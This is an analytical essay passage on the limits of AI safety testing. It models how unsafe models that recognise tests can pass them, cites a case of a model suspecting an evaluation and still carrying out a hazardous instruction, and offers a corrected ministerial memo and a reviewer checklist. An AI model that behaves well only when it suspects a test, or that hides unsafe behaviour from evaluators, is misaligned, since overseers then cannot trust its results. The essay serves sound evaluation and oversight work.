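If 10 per cent of 1,000 models are unsafe, and the test detects 90 per cent of the unsafe models and fails no safe ones, then 10 unsafe models pass along with all 900 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.1 per cent.

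Now suppose that half of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave well enough to pass. The test catches 90 per cent of the other 50, so 45 fail and 55 unsafe models pass in all. The chance that a passing model is unsafe rises to 55 in 955, or about 5.8 per cent. In general, if *u* is the share of unsafe models, *s* is the share the test catches when they don't recognise it, and *r* is the share of unsafe models that recognise the test and pass, the chance is

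*um*/(*um* + 1 − *u*), where *m* = 1 − *s*(1 − *r*)

With *s* at 90 per cent, the answer depends heavily on the other two numbers.

| Share of models that are unsafe | Chance that a passing model is unsafe if none recognise the test | If half of the unsafe models do | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 35.5% | 50% |

Nobody knows the recognition rate. Doctors can estimate how often a quick test misses a disease by comparing it with a slower, more reliable one, but no such test exists for unsafe models. The published awareness rates are no substitute, because they include models that recognise a test and behave no differently. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

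The recognition rate may also rise with capability. If it went from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance that a passing model is unsafe would increase from 5.8 to 8.4 per cent with the same test. A test's accuracy on last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on this year's, which usually concern a minister most.

Repeating the test helps much less than it does in medicine. If misses were independent, a second test would reduce the chance that a model that passes is unsafe from 1.1 to about 0.1 per cent. But if half of the unsafe models recognise both tests, the chance only falls from 5.8 to 5.3 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would barely lower it further.

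A 5.8 per cent risk also means something different for copies of one model, because either all of them are unsafe in this respect or none are. Among 1,000 patients with a negative result and the same chance of illness, about 58 would be ill. Finally, the calculation assumes that no safe model fails the tests. If a fifth of the safe models did, 180 would fail along with the 45 unsafe ones, and four in five of the models blocked by a regulator that acted on every failure would be safe.

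### Losses common to all three

All three vocabularies rely on measurements, which is a weakness with AI because the source of the harm can respond to being measured, even without any intention. If a developer trains a model until a detector stops finding bad behaviour, the training may remove the behaviour or only the signs that the detector looks for. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms also adapt, by designing products around the categories in AI rules, so that compliance can rise while harm moves elsewhere. The paper offers no data, but one example from outside AI is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to lower their emissions during official tests.

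AI capabilities also change faster than governments write rules, so a law that names a particular test could be out of date before it applies. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The post about Fable 5.2 says that its author had described an ability current models lacked, and that a new model had it four days later. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

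Base rates are also missing and will take time to establish. Suppose investigators somehow established that two of 25 frontier models were unsafe. Even if those models were typical of future ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 per cent. Health agencies calculate rates from thousands of patients, but only a few dozen frontier models exist, and they differ from one another.

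### Other fields with adaptive targets

Economists, bank supervisors and doctors could fairly reply that their fields have always dealt with targets that adapt. Card companies keep their fraud rules secret and change them as criminals learn to avoid them. Bank supervisors moved to daily averages because banks were temporarily improving their figures for reporting dates, a practice called window dressing. Bacteria adapt without intending to. Some hospital strains became resistant to penicillin within a few years of its widespread use, and doctors now hold certain antibiotics in reserve.

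Antibiotic resistance is probably the closest of these parallels, because it arises through selection rather than anyone's plan. It also suggests a sensible policy, much as Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend, in which evaluators could keep some tests secret, never let developers train on them, and replace them regularly. So the problem lies less in the three fields than in which of their tools officials borrow. One-off approvals and annual scores rely on the target staying fairly stable, while the methods used against fraud and antibiotic resistance allow for it to change.

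AI evaluators have an option that the other fields lack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Bank supervisors can't make a banker forget that an inspector is present. But outside evaluators seldom have the access to a model's internals that this method requires, and O'Brien wants American authorities to set standards for such access.

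More realistic tests help too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated ordinary use as closely as possible and brought three measures of awareness to within 2.6 times their rates in real use.

The comparison with banking and medicine works less well for rare harms. A bank learns which frauds it missed when customers complain, and a doctor learns that a drug has failed when the patient doesn't recover. Each failure improves the next test. A model that behaves well until it can do serious damage gives evaluators no early failures to learn from.

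### Who gains authority

Each vocabulary also gives some people more say over what happens. When AI risk is described as an economic problem, treasury economists decide which harms to count, and harms without a price tend to count for less. Companies also gain influence, since they hold most of the figures on costs. When it is described as a financial problem, central banks gain power, and they are usually independent of ministers and keep most supervisory data confidential. When it is described as a public health problem, doctors and epidemiologists decide what counts as a case and may advise governments to restrict what people do. AI safety researchers have an interest in the choice of vocabulary too, because they lose influence if officials can manage the problem without them.

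Critics complain that such technical labels hide political choices. Hacker and colleagues review several versions of this complaint about "systemic risk" in EU law. Griffin argues that turning so broad a term into specific duties involves value judgements and power struggles among regulators, companies, experts and campaigners. Palumbo asks how much political discretion the law grants, and to whom, and finds that financial regulators have clearer mandates. Others call the result "risk theatre", meaning the duties look strict but nobody has settled which risks they cover.

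The diagnostic calculation contains a choice of this kind. Suppose a regulator could make the original test stricter, so that it caught 95 of the 100 unsafe models instead of 90 but also failed 45 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is unsafe would fall from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent. For each additional unsafe model it stopped, the regulator would hold back nine safe ones. A statistician can calculate that ratio, but whether the stricter test is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it, and who would have benefited from the nine safe models.

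Technical labels have some merit, though. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt numerical rules because outsiders don't trust their judgement. Such rules can protect companies and citizens from arbitrary decisions, and American developers might have welcomed one in the summer of 2026, when nobody could tell them what a model had to do to pass. The complaint against technical labels is strongest when experts choose the acceptable level of risk and present their choice as a finding. A legislature can avoid this by setting the level itself, or by stating openly that it has asked an agency to do so.

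### A memo and its repair

Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend printing an original safety claim next to a restricted version, with the reason for each restriction. The same method works for a minister's briefing. Here is a misleading paragraph about an imaginary model:

> The new model has passed its safety screening. The screening catches 90 per cent of unsafe models, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that this one is unsafe. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested and hide unsafe behaviour, but this one showed no sign of that, so it is safe to approve.

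A repaired version might read:

> The developer ran the model on 400 simulated tasks, and it broke none of the rules under test. We do not know whether it recognised the tests. Some models behave better when they suspect a test, and others have done worse in tests than in real use. Nobody knows how many models like this one are unsafe. To illustrate the risk, I will assume that one in ten is unsafe and that the test catches 90 per cent of the unsafe models that do not recognise it. The chance that this model is unsafe is then about 1 per cent if no unsafe models recognise the test, and about 6 per cent if half of them recognise it and pass. It is your decision whether to accept that risk. I recommend a limited release first, which the developer can reverse, while an outside evaluator compares the model's behaviour in tests and in use.

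| Misleading wording | What is wrong | How the repair deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| "passed its safety screening" | It omits who ran the test and what it covered, and "screening" suggests a medical test of known accuracy | Names the developer and describes the tasks |
| "only a 10 per cent chance" | It confuses the share of unsafe models that the test misses with the chance that a passing model is unsafe | States the assumed base rate and gives two results |
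| "pretend to be good" | It asserts a motive and a direction that the evidence doesn't support in general | Says that results can err either way |
| "showed no sign of that" | Models can recognise a test without mentioning it | Says that nobody knows |
| "therefore safe to approve" | It presents a judgement about acceptable risk as a test result | Leaves the judgement to the minister and recommends a reversible step |

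The second error exaggerates the danger if one model in ten is unsafe, but it would understate the danger if more than about half were unsafe.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has already tested the analogy can check the finished text with these questions:

- Does the text keep the original claim's actor, mechanism, condition and evidence?
- Has a claim about what a model can do become a claim about what it tends to do, or the reverse?
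- Is each number a measurement, an estimate or an illustration, and what is its denominator?
- Could the model have recognised the test, and has anyone compared its behaviour in real use?
- Does the comparison bring in a motive, such as greed or deceit, that nobody has shown?
- Which version of the model does the evidence cover, and when will someone check it again?
- Which agency, profession or company gains power or money if the minister accepts this wording?
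- Which sentences are value judgements, and does the text leave them to someone entitled to make them?
- What finding would change the recommendation?
- Would the researchers who made the original claim accept this version of it?
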